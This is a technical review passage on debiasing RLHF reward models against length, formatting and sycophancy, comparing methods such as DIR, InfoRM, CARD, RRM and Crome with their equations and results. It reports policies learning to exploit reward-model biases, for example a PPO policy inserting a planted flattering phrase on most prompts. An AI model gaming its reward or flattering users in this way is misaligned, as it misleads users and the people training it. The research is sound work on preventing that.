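On conversations from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then was much flatter and in places fell slightly. Reward therefore rose most per token as very short answers grew to an ordinary length. The curve is hard to interpret as pure bias, because a 20-token answer often leaves out something the user needed. A perfect reward model would probably show some of the same rise, and the third stage would remove it.

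The curve also depends only on length, so its shape is the same for every kind of prompt. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), which splits a reward model's internal representation into a part that should affect the reward and a part that shouldn't, found the opposite slope in mathematical reasoning, where the comparison reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer answers.

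FiMi-RM narrowed the gap in accuracy between pairs where raters chose the longer answer and pairs where they chose the shorter one. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on the former and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on the latter. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.8%. With Gemma2-9B, the shift was larger, but overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

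Zhao and colleagues interpret the drop in accuracy on the first kind of pair as a success, since the reward model no longer relies on a shortcut, whereas Bu and colleagues treated the same pattern as a failure. The overall accuracy results support Zhao and colleagues' interpretation on this data. In their tests, ODIN also lost almost no overall accuracy with Qwen and gained more than a point with Gemma. The accuracy lost by separating length from quality seems to depend on how much else the reward model has learned from the data, and on WebGPT it had learned little.

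The team tested policies with AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts GPT-4's verdicts for answer length. In best-of-8 sampling with Qwen, answers chosen by the standard reward model scored 68.3%, those chosen by ODIN 71.4% and those chosen by FiMi-RM 72.6%. Under GRPO, the policy trained with FiMi-RM scored 67.4%, compared with 58.8% for the one trained with the standard model, and its answers were 22% shorter.

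The evidence that the curve matters is weaker. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the small network with a straight line, $\hat r = a\ell + b$, the best-of-8 score was 71.7%, less than a point below the full method. With a polynomial it was 67.1%, worse than no correction. Correlation doesn't change when one variable is rescaled or shifted, so penalising correlation with $a\ell+b$ is the same as penalising correlation with length itself, which is ODIN's condition on its quality head. The straight-line version did as well as ODIN without a length head or a curve. Most of the benefit in these experiments apparently comes from the correlation penalty, and a one-point difference could easily be noise.

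### What preference pairs cannot separate

All of these designs assume that a reward model can learn from preference pairs how much of a choice was due to quality and how much to length. This assumption can fail. Suppose raters choose an answer 65% of the time when it is 200 tokens longer than the other, which corresponds to a score lead of 0.6. They may care only about completeness, with each extra 100 tokens typically adding completeness worth 0.3. Or they may simply like length, at 0.3 per 100 tokens. Both explanations predict the same choices and give the same Bradley–Terry loss. A quality score uncorrelated with length is the same for both answers in either case, which is right if raters simply like length but wrong if they care about completeness.

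To see what such a score does measure, write quality as

$$q = a\ell + e,$$

where $a\ell$ is the quality that typically comes with length and $e$ is the rest, uncorrelated with length. If the correlation with length has to be zero, only $e$ can survive. An answer gets credit for being better than is usual at its length, and none for the quality that usually comes with being longer. In practice the reward loses only part of this credit, because ODIN and FiMi-RM measure correlation mostly between prompts and leave many comparisons within a prompt alone. A stricter method would lose more. Li and colleagues penalise mutual information, which also registers curved relationships, and calibration methods subtract a fitted length trend after training, but if either made the reward fully independent of length, it would discard $a\ell$ as well.

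*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes that hidden factors, such as accuracy or tone, generate each answer. It proves that if the developer can measure the unwanted feature, as with length, then under fairly mild conditions a method can recover all the factors that are statistically independent of that feature. This guarantee is strong, but it covers only those factors. Completeness is not independent of length, so the method discards it.

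Their other theorem covers features that nobody has measured, and it relies on differences between raters. Suppose one rater cares about accuracy, completeness and bullet points, and another about accuracy, completeness and jokes. Under further assumptions, including that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of the factors, a method can recover the part they share, which is accuracy and completeness. This works only if every rater responds to all the factors that matter and no unwanted factor influences every rater. If length also impresses every rater, it ends up in the shared part, and Ng and colleagues note that nothing in the data would distinguish it from a genuine reason.

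Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use causal inference to reach a similar conclusion. Estimating the separate effects of two features requires data in which every combination occurs, including long answers with little information and short answers with a lot. If the features always occur together, no amount of data can separate their effects, and if they nearly always do, the amount needed becomes very large. They also note that the ideal length for a summary differs from that for a story, which is a reason to let the value of length depend on the prompt, as Bu and colleagues do.

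But they identify a problem that also affects prompt weights. When people rate answers to their own questions, the prompt carries information about the rater. In their example, medical experts ask about specialised topics and prefer detailed, technical answers. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to score detailed answers to such questions higher, even though a patient who asked the same question might want two plain sentences.

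They propose changing how developers collect preferences, by varying one feature at a time. For length, raters could compare an answer with a padded copy that adds 200 tokens and no information. Raters who care only about completeness should choose the padded copy about half the time, or less if padding annoys them, while raters who like length itself should still choose it 65% of the time.

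## Removing bias information from the model's internal representation

A correlation penalty acts on the reward itself and misses any relationship with length that isn't roughly linear. Several teams have instead changed the internal state from which the reward model computes its score. If that state holds no information about which answer is longer, the score can't favour the longer one. Papadatos and Freedman used a probe of the internal activations to penalise sycophancy. DIR, a method that Li and colleagues developed at Alibaba, trains the reward model until a similar probe can no longer detect the bias.

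### Mutual information

DIR measures the link between reward and bias with mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right].$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is the probability of seeing $x$ and $y$ together, and $p(x)\,p(y)$ is what that probability would be if they were independent. Mutual information is zero only when the variables are independent. Suppose answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens are equally common and receive rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The correlation between length and reward is zero, but the mutual information is 0.64 nats because length determines the reward.

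DIR's objective is

$$\max\; I(v;\,x, y_1, y_2) - \lambda\, I(v;\,b),$$

where $v$ is the reward model's verdict on which of two answers is better, $b$ is a label for the bias, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Minimising the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss already maximises a lower bound on the first term, so only the second term is new.

### A classifier that looks for the bias

Nobody can calculate the second term exactly for a large network, so Li and colleagues estimate an upper bound. The reward model computes its verdict from the final hidden states of the two answers, so the verdict can't reveal more about the bias than those states do. The team takes the difference between the states, $\Delta h = h_c - h_r$, and trains a two-layer classifier $q$ to predict the label from it. For a batch of $B$ pairs, the estimate is

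$$\hat I = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i \Big[\log q(b_i \mid \Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_j \log q(b_j \mid \Delta h_i)\Big].$$

The first part is the log-probability that the classifier gives each pair's own label, and the second is the average log-probability it gives to all the labels in the batch. If both labels are equally common and the classifier always gives the right one a probability of 80%, the estimate is 0.69. If the classifier can only guess, the estimate is zero.

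Training alternates between two updates:

1. With the reward model fixed, the classifier learns to predict the labels better.
2. With the classifier fixed, the reward model learns to lower the Bradley–Terry loss plus $\lambda \hat I$.

The loss in the paper has the opposite sign on the estimate. This is presumably a misprint, since it would make the bias easier to detect, contrary to the stated aim. Without the first update, the reward model could make an outdated classifier fail just by encoding length in a new way. The whole procedure took 67 minutes, compared with 50 for a standard reward model.

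A larger network might still detect information that this classifier misses. But the layer that produces the score is normally linear, so the difference between two answers' scores is a weighted sum of the entries in $\Delta h$. In principle, the score therefore can't depend on information that a two-layer classifier couldn't detect.

For length, the label records only whether the chosen answer is longer, because an exact token count is very hard to predict from a hidden state and a poor classifier gives a poor estimate. The relative label also makes the method less strict. If $\Delta h$ contained no information about whether the chosen answer was longer, the reward model would be equally accurate on pairs where raters chose the longer answer and pairs where they chose the shorter one, but it could still prefer longer answers overall. For example, if raters chose the longer answer in 66%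 of pairs, and the model's preference matched theirs 70% of the time in both groups, it would prefer the longer answer in 56% of pairs. The method can therefore preserve some of the quality that comes with length. However, the label is the same for a difference of five tokens as for a difference of 500.

### The length test

Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on 80,000 preference pairs published by Skywork. With the prompt included, the chosen answers averaged 623 tokens and the rejected ones 707. Yet the standard reward model's scores on RM-Bench had a correlation of 0.533 with length. The team concludes that Bradley–Terry training produces a preference for length even when the data contain none.

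The averages don't establish this. If the chosen answer were 50 tokens longer in nine pairs and 1,300 tokens shorter in a tenth, the gap in averages would be almost the same, even though the longer answer would win nine times out of ten. The correlation also appears to be calculated across all prompts together rather than within each prompt.

DIR lowered the correlation to 0.468, the lowest of the methods compared, but the drop is modest. This may be partly because the correlation pools answers to different prompts, while DIR's label compares only answers to the same prompt and so does little to reduce differences between prompts.

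A stronger correction had a much larger effect. Raising λ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on RM-Bench's hard setting, where style favours the wrong answer, from 47.9% to 64.4%. On the easy setting, where style favours the right answer, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 74.9%. Overall accuracy stayed near 70%, so the reward model relied much less on style without becoming worse on average. However, accuracy on RewardBench fell sharply, and Li and colleagues use λ = 1 because they consider λ = 10 an overcorrection. That judgement depends on the benchmark, since RewardBench doesn't set style against substance and some of the lost accuracy may have come from style.

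The team then used PPO to train policies and averaged their scores on nine tests of reasoning, knowledge, coding and instruction following. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 62.8 before this training, 66.2 after training with DIR, and 63.3 after training with Skywork's standard public reward model.

TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, accounts for 2.6 points of the 3.4-point average gain over the starting policy. Accuracy on it rose from 32.6% to 55.9%, while the other eight tests gained an average of 0.9 points. The policy is unlikely to have learned so many facts from PPO on 20,000 general prompts. Training with a plain length penalty also raised TriviaQA accuracy to 47.2%, so the starting policy probably gave many correct answers in a form that the test didn't accept.

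The other comparisons are better evidence for DIR. Without TriviaQA, its policy still scores 2.4 points higher than the Skywork policy. A second starting policy, with no earlier preference training, improved from 55.7 to 59.3, and TriviaQA accounted for only 0.4 points of the gain. On a set of difficult chat prompts, the average length of the first policy's answers fell from 754 tokens to 679, and an AI judge preferred them to the starting policy's answers 54.3% of the time.

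### A planted phrase as sycophancy

For sycophancy, Li and colleagues planted a bias in HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. In 20%, 40% or 80% of the training pairs, they added "Yes, you are right." to the start of one answer. The phrase went to the chosen answer in 30%, 50% or 70% of those pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest.

They compared DIR with a standard reward model and with the method from *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which compresses the reward model's internal state without using bias labels. For five of the nine settings, the table shows accuracy on test pairs in which the phrase comes before the worse answer.

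| Training pairs altered | Phrase on chosen answer | Standard | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 83.1% | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| 40% | 70% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 88.6% |
| 80% | 70% | 79.7% | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| 80% | 50% | 85.3% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| 80% | 30% | 90.7% | 91.9% | 92.2% |

DIR usually did best, but InfoRM did better when the phrase was rare and appeared mostly in chosen answers. On test pairs without the phrase, InfoRM also did better than DIR in four of the nine settings.

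The last row of the table is an easier test than it looks. When the phrase mostly comes before rejected answers in training, a reward model learns to penalise it, so it does better on pairs where the phrase comes before the worse answer. The standard model scored 90.7% on those pairs and 82.3% on pairs without the phrase. DIR may have learned some of the same penalty. Even when the phrase carried no information about quality, DIR scored 90.3% with it and 86.2% without it, although the two sets of pairs may differ in other ways. Putting the phrase before the better answer would show whether DIR overcorrects, but the team doesn't report that test.

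A fixed phrase is also a very easy form of sycophancy to remove. It is always the same four words in the same place, so a program can label it without error, and deleting it leaves the rest of the answer intact. Real agreement can run through a whole answer. The planted phrase also appeared whether or not the user was right. To label real sycophancy for DIR, a developer would need the same kind of reliable detector that a reward penalty requires.

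Correcting for length and sycophancy at once weakened both corrections. When 40% of pairs were altered and the phrase was on the chosen answer 70% of the time, a model with a separate classifier for each bias scored 84.4% on the phrase test, compared with 88.6% when DIR targeted sycophancy alone. Its correlation with length was 0.445, which was higher than the 0.424 when DIR targeted length alone but lower than the standard model's 0.481.

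### The formatting test

The third test used about 72,000 preference pairs with a small number of false examples added. In 0.7% of the training pairs, an answer in bold beat the same answer in plain text, and in 1.4% an answer formatted as a list won in the same way. These examples were enough to make a standard reward model prefer bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%.

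Deleting the biased examples worked about as well, with rates of 49.0% and 52.5%. But the resulting model averaged only 78.4% accuracy across the four parts of RewardBench, compared with 84.5% for the standard model and 88.7% for DIR.

Li and colleagues take this as evidence that deletion damages what the reward model learns about quality. That explanation is hard to accept if they deleted only the examples they had added, which made up about 2% of the data and taught the model only to prefer formatting. That preference might have helped on RewardBench if the better answers there tend to have more formatting, but then DIR should have lost accuracy too. Variation between training runs may account for some of the gap. The result is better evidence that DIR can neutralise a planted bias without losing accuracy than that deletion is harmful.

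### Compression without a bias label

DIR can remove only a bias that the developer has named and labelled. InfoRM needs no label. It replaces the reward model's internal state with a noisy summary $S$, which in the best setting contains 128 numbers. For each answer, the network produces an average and a spread for every number, draws a random value from that range, and computes the reward from the values drawn. Training maximises

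$$\log\sigma\big(r(S_c)-r(S_r)\big) - \kappa\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(S_c)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(S_r)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\Big],$$

where κ sets the strength of the compression and $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ is standard random noise. A number that is pure noise costs nothing, and the cost rises as the number reveals more about the answer. The summary therefore keeps only features that improve the prediction of raters' choices by enough to justify their cost.

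Compressing the model's internal representation removes features that predict raters' choices poorly, which aren't always the ones that ought to be removed. If longer answers win only slightly more often, compression may discard length, but it may also discard a rare sign of real quality. If raters chose the longer answer in two-thirds of pairs, as in *ODIN*'s test data, length is a useful predictor and the compressed representation will probably keep it. Li and colleagues similarly object that nothing in InfoRM's objective refers to the bias.

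Experiments with InfoRM have given mixed results. Miao and colleagues found that, on prompts from a dozen datasets, policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than policies trained with a standard reward model. GPT-4, which judged each pair in both orders, preferred the InfoRM policy on 54.5% of helpfulness prompts and the standard policy on 12.0%. The standard policy had no KL penalty, and adding one narrowed the result to 49.0% against 19.5%. But in Li and colleagues' length experiment, the policy trained with InfoRM ended with the same average score as the starting policy, 62.8. In the mathematical experiments of *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, the InfoRM policy solved 48.0% of problems, compared with 67.8% for a policy trained with a standard reward model and 66.9% before training. Both unfavourable results come from teams with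 competing methods, and these teams may have tuned InfoRM less carefully than their own methods.

The compressed summary can also be used to monitor training. Miao and colleagues found that the summaries of answers GPT-4 flagged as repetitive, evasive or off the point lay far from those of the starting policy's answers, and they turned this distance into a warning signal. A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the starting policy's answers vary in each direction. This kind of monitoring can reveal problems that nobody has named in advance, but it might miss a policy that simply becomes a little wordier.

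CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, also works without bias labels. It splits its representation into two parts and computes the reward from only one. An extra output learns to predict raters' choices from the unused part, while the rest of the network learns to make those predictions fail. This removes information about preferences from the part that doesn't affect the reward, whereas DIR removes information about the bias from the state that determines it. CausalRM's step alone can't keep length out of the reward, because if length helps predict raters' choices, training will push it out of the unused part, and the reward can still depend on it.

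CausalRM's results are better than we would expect from this argument. On mathematical answers, the average reward it gave hardly changed with length, and the policy trained with it solved 74.0% of problems. Its sycophancy test is less informative, because the planted phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", doesn't express agreement with anything.

### Invariance and a guarantee

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from a stricter definition. A reward is free of length bias if an answer would have earned the same score had only its length been different. Training directly on this definition requires counterfactual pairs, which are hard to build for length. Instead, the team enforces a condition that follows from the definition under their causal assumptions, which is that the reward must be statistically independent of length. They sort answers into groups by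 length and add a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\,P_{m'}(r)\big).$$

Here $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of rewards in group $m$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions, so the penalty applies even when two groups have the same average reward but different spreads.

As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, independence is necessary for invariance but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose long answers in the data are worse by 0.5 and the reward model gives them a length bonus of 0.5. Long and short answers can then have identical reward distributions, even though padding any answer still raises its score.

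A second, conditional version of the method applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers. Chosen answers can then be longer and score higher overall, as long as length does not affect scores within each group. The team tested both versions by planting the phrase "Yes, you are right." and training policies with PPO. With a standard reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers on 92.7% of test prompts. The original penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and the conditional one to 19.8%. These results show that the penalty can weaken a planted habit, but the user in these prompts always suggested the correct answer, so the experiment did not test agreement with users who are wrong.

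The conditional version was also tested on film reviews with planted links between topics and positive ratings. On reviews that mentioned those topics, it lowered average accuracy from 74% to 58%, while the original penalty raised it to 88%. Li and colleagues argue that forcing whole distributions to match can erase real differences in quality. Only the conditional version's result fits that concern.

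Ng and colleagues based their method, CARD, on their theorem about measurable features. An encoder divides the information in a text into a bias-free part and a bias-related part, and a decoder reconstructs the text from both. Training penalizes any dependence between the bias-free part and the bias label. The team then trains the reward model on the bias-free part alone.

The theorem's guarantee, that this part keeps every factor independent of the bias, relies on three main assumptions:

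- The text determines every hidden factor exactly.
- Any event that depends on the bias-related factors changes in probability when the label changes.
- The trained network reproduces the true joint distribution of texts and labels.

An encoder trained on limited data can satisfy the last assumption only approximately. In simulated data with known factors, the recovered factors matched the true ones with an average $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match.

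The tests on text used BERT and GPT-2, two small language models from 2018 and 2019. Ng and colleagues again planted "Yes, you are right.", but included users who suggested wrong answers and varied how often the phrase accompanied the better answer. CARD's lowest accuracy across these conditions was 63%, compared with 54% for Wang and colleagues' penalty, 47% for a standard reward model and 49% for random scores. Ng and colleagues didn't train a policy with CARD or test their other theorem, which is based on differences between raters.

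## Training pairs built to break the link between style and preference

Separate outputs and penalties on the internal state change how a reward model learns from preference data. Another approach changes the data itself by adding pairs in which style doesn't predict the winner. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar wanted raters to compare answers that differ in one feature. Most teams instead have a language model write the second answer, so the approach depends on how well that model can change one feature without changing others.

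*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used rewritten answers both to measure and to reduce biases toward five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy.

### Rewriting an answer twice

The team built its test pairs with the double rewrite that Reber and colleagues used to measure length bias. GPT-4o answers a question, rewrites the answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrites that version to remove the feature. The test compares the two rewrites.

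An example from Reber and colleagues shows why a single rewrite isn't enough. They asked GPT-4o to change a typo-filled film review that began with a vowel so that it began with a consonant. GPT-4o also fixed the typos, and the review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. A second rewrite, which began with a vowel again and had no typos, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with only the first rewrite would wrongly suggest that the reward model penalizes opening vowels.

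Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 questions for each feature. For length, lists and jargon, the questions came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the team generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. The vagueness questions needed specialist knowledge of language-processing research, so team members judged those pairs.

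The team used two measures. Skew is its name for the reward model's preference rate. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the model disagrees with the human majority. For pair $i$, let $m_i$ be 1 if the model prefers the answer with more of the feature and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i$ record the majority's choice in the same way. Then

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|.$$

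Skew should match the rate at which people choose the answer with the feature, which need not be 50%, and miscalibration should be zero. A model can do well on skew and badly on miscalibration. If people and the model each pick the flattering answer in half the pairs, but never in the same pairs, skew matches the human rate exactly and miscalibration is 100%.

### What people and reward models preferred

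The team tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs. The models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose the list 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. They chose the sycophantic answer somewhat less often than people, who chose it about half the time. Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

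On these rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but the difference in sign matters more because it means that, on average, the models rewarded features that people mildly disliked.

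The team then searched 2,500 of the training pairs for the source of these preferences. When only one of the two answers used a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. The team suspects that reward models amplify small imbalances like these, as the WebGPT reward model did with length.

That explanation works less well for length here. The correlation between length and human choices was about the same in the training sample as on the rewritten pairs, where people usually preferred the shorter answer. The labels therefore don't obviously explain why the models favoured length. The team also didn't train a model on balanced data, so the evidence that the imbalances caused the biases is only correlational.

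### Making the biased answer lose

The remedy, called counterfactual data augmentation, starts with a training pair in which neither answer has the feature. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected answer to add it, and in the new pair the original chosen answer is labeled as better than the rewrite. The team fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature.

For the question about modern art, suppose the chosen answer explains that much modern art takes great skill, and scores 1.0. The rejected answer says only that tastes differ, and scores 0.6. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected answer to begin by praising the user's eye for craftsmanship, and the reward model adds 0.7 for the flattery, raising the score to 1.3. The model then ranks the rewritten answer above the chosen one, with a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.85. Removing the flattery bonus would lower the loss to 0.51.

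However, the loss keeps falling if the model penalises flattery, reaching 0.31 at a penalty of 0.6. The flattery appears only in the rejected answer, so nothing in these pairs keeps the model from moving past zero to a penalty. If half the pairs had the flattery in the chosen answer instead, with the same gap in quality, the average loss would be lowest with neither a bonus nor a penalty.

Fine-tuning reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5% and left RewardBench scores almost unchanged. The table gives the change for each feature in percentage points. The last column, calculated from the team's reported agreement rates, shows how often all three judges chose the same answer after the team removed ties and fully split votes.

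| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration | Judges unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 | 57% |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 | 32% |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 | 16% |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 | 22% |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 | 42% |

All of the improvement in the average came from vagueness and jargon. For length, the models' preference for longer answers clearly weakened, but their agreement with people on individual pairs barely improved.

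For sycophancy, miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the models already favoured sycophantic answers less than people did and the new pairs pushed them further that way. If every changed choice was a switch from the sycophantic answer to the plain one, about three-quarters of the switches went against the human majority.

The interval for this increase easily includes zero, and the human votes are a weak standard. All three judges agreed on only 22% of the sycophancy pairs, less than the 25% expected from three coin tosses. If 60% of people preferred the plain answer in every pair, a majority of three judges would still pick the sycophantic one 35% of the time, so a reward model that always scored the plain answer higher would have a miscalibration of 35%. Much of the measured 40.6% may therefore be disagreement among people,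 which no change to the reward model can remove.

A reward model also probably shouldn't score sycophantic answers as highly as people do. If raters are drawn to flattery, a model that scores it lower than they do may be better. But the test can't settle this, because GPT-4o was instructed to validate the user's view and mirror their language, and the questions mostly asked for opinions. A preference for a warmer tone is different from a preference for answers that agree with a user's factual errors.

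This kind of training might suit AI judges better, but the team didn't fine-tune any of the ones it tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, far more often than people did.

Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on pairs for length, jargon and vagueness together. The preference for longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the human rate, and RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%. The mixture left out sycophancy, although Lamparth and colleagues identify it as one of the features a length correction is most likely to affect. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a policy with any of the corrected reward models.

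### Three other kinds of pair

Three other papers build their pairs differently. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) separates length from content. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reuses answers to other prompts. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), changes the quality of answers and leaves style alone as far as possible.

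| Method | New pair | Label | Intended lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Chosen answer; rejected answer with a bias added | First is better | Don't reward the feature |
| Kim and colleagues | Short answer; longer answer cut to the same length | First is better | Don't reward length |
| Kim and colleagues | Original answer; equally long version with worse content | First is better | Reward content |
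| RRM | Answer to the prompt; answer to another prompt | First is better | Use the prompt |
| RRM | Two answers to other prompts | Tie | Don't reward style alone |
| Crome | Answer; version with one quality made worse | First is better | Reward that quality |
| Crome | Two answers placed under an unrelated question | Tie | Don't reward style alone |

Kim and colleagues first looked for pairs in which a reward model's preference depended on length. Suppose the model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. GPT-4o-mini shortens A to B's length while trying to keep its meaning, and if the model now prefers B, its preference has flipped. They made several rewrites for each pair and called the pair length-biased if more than half of the comparisons flipped. Of the 49,861 pairs tested, 47% were length-biased. For those pairs, they added training examples in which B is preferred to the shortened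 A, and others in which A is preferred to an equally long but less accurate or less informative version of itself.

The label on the first kind of example is questionable. It declares B the winner, although the team had selected pairs in which the original label favoured the longer answer, A. The evidence for reversing the label is that a reward model scored A above B at full length but below B once A was shortened. If shortening A removed a useful detail, B may be better than the shortened A but still worse than the full one. A classifier checked the rewrites for changes in meaning and discarded fewer than 1% of them, so either GPT-4o-mini preserved meaning very reliably or the check was lenient.

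On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred the much shorter answer, the retrained 3-billion-parameter reward model picked that answer 49.3% of the time, up from 24.9%. That is a large reduction in length bias, but guessing would score 50%. Every RewardBench category also ended near 50%, as it would if the model were guessing. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1%, while accuracy on safety rose from 33.4% to 52.9%. Kim and colleagues nonetheless take the slight rise in the overall average, from 48.6% to 50.6%, as a sign that general performance didn't suffer.

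The policy results are surprisingly good for such a weak reward model. After PPO, the policy trained with it won 32.6% of comparisons with a Llama 2 chat model, compared with 28.5% for the policy trained with the original reward model. The first policy's answers were also 45% shorter. With AlpacaEval's length adjustment, the win rates were 37.2% and 19.0%. A policy trained with *ODIN*'s two-headed design wrote similarly short answers but had an adjusted win rate of only 12.2%, so brevity alone doesn't explain the result. The retrained reward model probably contained some useful signal that RewardBench didn't measure.

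### Borrowing answers from other prompts

RRM makes new pairs by reusing answers from other training examples, so it doesn't need a language model to rewrite anything. If one example is about exercise and another about tax, the tax answer can serve as a losing answer to the exercise question. Singhal and colleagues had tried a small version of this in 2023 with their mismatched pairs. Liu, Xiong and colleagues applied it to 700,000 preference pairs and added pairs of two irrelevant answers, labelled as ties. Most of the new pairs were too easy to be useful, so they took a random half and kept only the pairs on which an earlier reward model was wrong or unsure. The final training set had 2.4 million pairs.

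These additions dilute the link between style and preference. The longer answer won about 60% of the original pairs. If it won 50% of the 1.7 million new pairs, it would win about 53% of all pairs, and the log-odds of the longer answer winning would fall from 0.41 to about 0.12. The same arithmetic applies to bold text, stock phrases and any other feature that tends to appear in chosen answers, including those nobody has thought to measure.

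With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose by 14 points on difficult chat but fell by 4 on reasoning. Liu, Xiong and colleagues then trained policies with direct preference optimisation, using each reward model to label the policy's own answers. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and answers became 29% shorter. ODIN scored 48.3% on the same test, though it was slightly ahead on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. These were 2024 models, but *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the approach effective.

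Labelling two irrelevant answers as a tie has a limited effect, however, because a reward model can learn to ignore length when answers are off topic and still favour longer answers when they are relevant. The method is also poorly suited to sycophancy, because it targets features that can be recognised from the answers alone, such as a flattering first sentence. Whether an answer sides with a mistaken user depends on the prompt, and moving the answer to another prompt removes the claim it agreed with.

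### Changing quality instead of style

Crome has Gemini 2.0 Flash list the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance, and then rewrite answers to improve or damage one quality at a time. Developers don't have to name biases in advance, which is useful because it is hard to list all the ways an answer can look better than it is.

A better answer often has a different style too. Adding a missing cause to an answer about a war also makes it longer, so the new pair could teach the reward model to favour length. Crome therefore shows the same two answers again under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. The missing cause no longer matters, but the difference in length remains. For a score difference of $\Delta$, the loss on a tie is

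$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is lowest when the two scores are equal.

Srivastava and colleagues trained Crome, RRM and a standard reward model on the same preference data. With Gemma-2-9B as a pairwise judge, RewardBench accuracy was 87.8% for Crome, 82.5% for RRM and 81.2% for the standard model. Most of Crome's advantage over RRM came from safety and reasoning. Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat in three of six comparisons, which covered different base models and types of reward model. Difficult chat was also where RRM had made its largest gain over an ordinary reward model.

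The team also tested whether rankings stayed the same after changes that should preserve meaning, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions. Crome did better than the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of change. In best-of-32 sampling, GPT-4 rated Crome's selections better on 44.8% of prompts and the standard model's better on 21.9%, with ties on the rest. These results suggest that irrelevant features affect Crome less in general, but they don't isolate length or sycophancy. Crome's unrelated-question ties have the same limitation as RRM's.

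### Checking labels at scale

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also worked on the training data. They collected 40 million existing preference pairs and tried to establish which labels were right, rather than writing new answers.

1. People verified a small set of pairs. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code, but made the final decision themselves.
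2. The team trained a reward model and found its mistakes on the verified pairs. They retrieved up to eight similar unverified pairs for each mistake, and language models labelled those with verified examples as a guide. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.
3. For the remaining data, the reward model checked the existing labels. Language models reviewed the pairs on which it disagreed, and a second reward model, trained only on human-verified labels, provided another filter.

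The final training set contained 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on them scored 86.5% in RM-Bench's hard setting, compared with 49.3% for its predecessor of the same size. A version also trained on the discarded pairs, with their labels reversed, scored 93.5%. Careful labelling can remove most of a reward model's style bias, even with an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. However, several newer reward models have overcorrected and penalise long answers.

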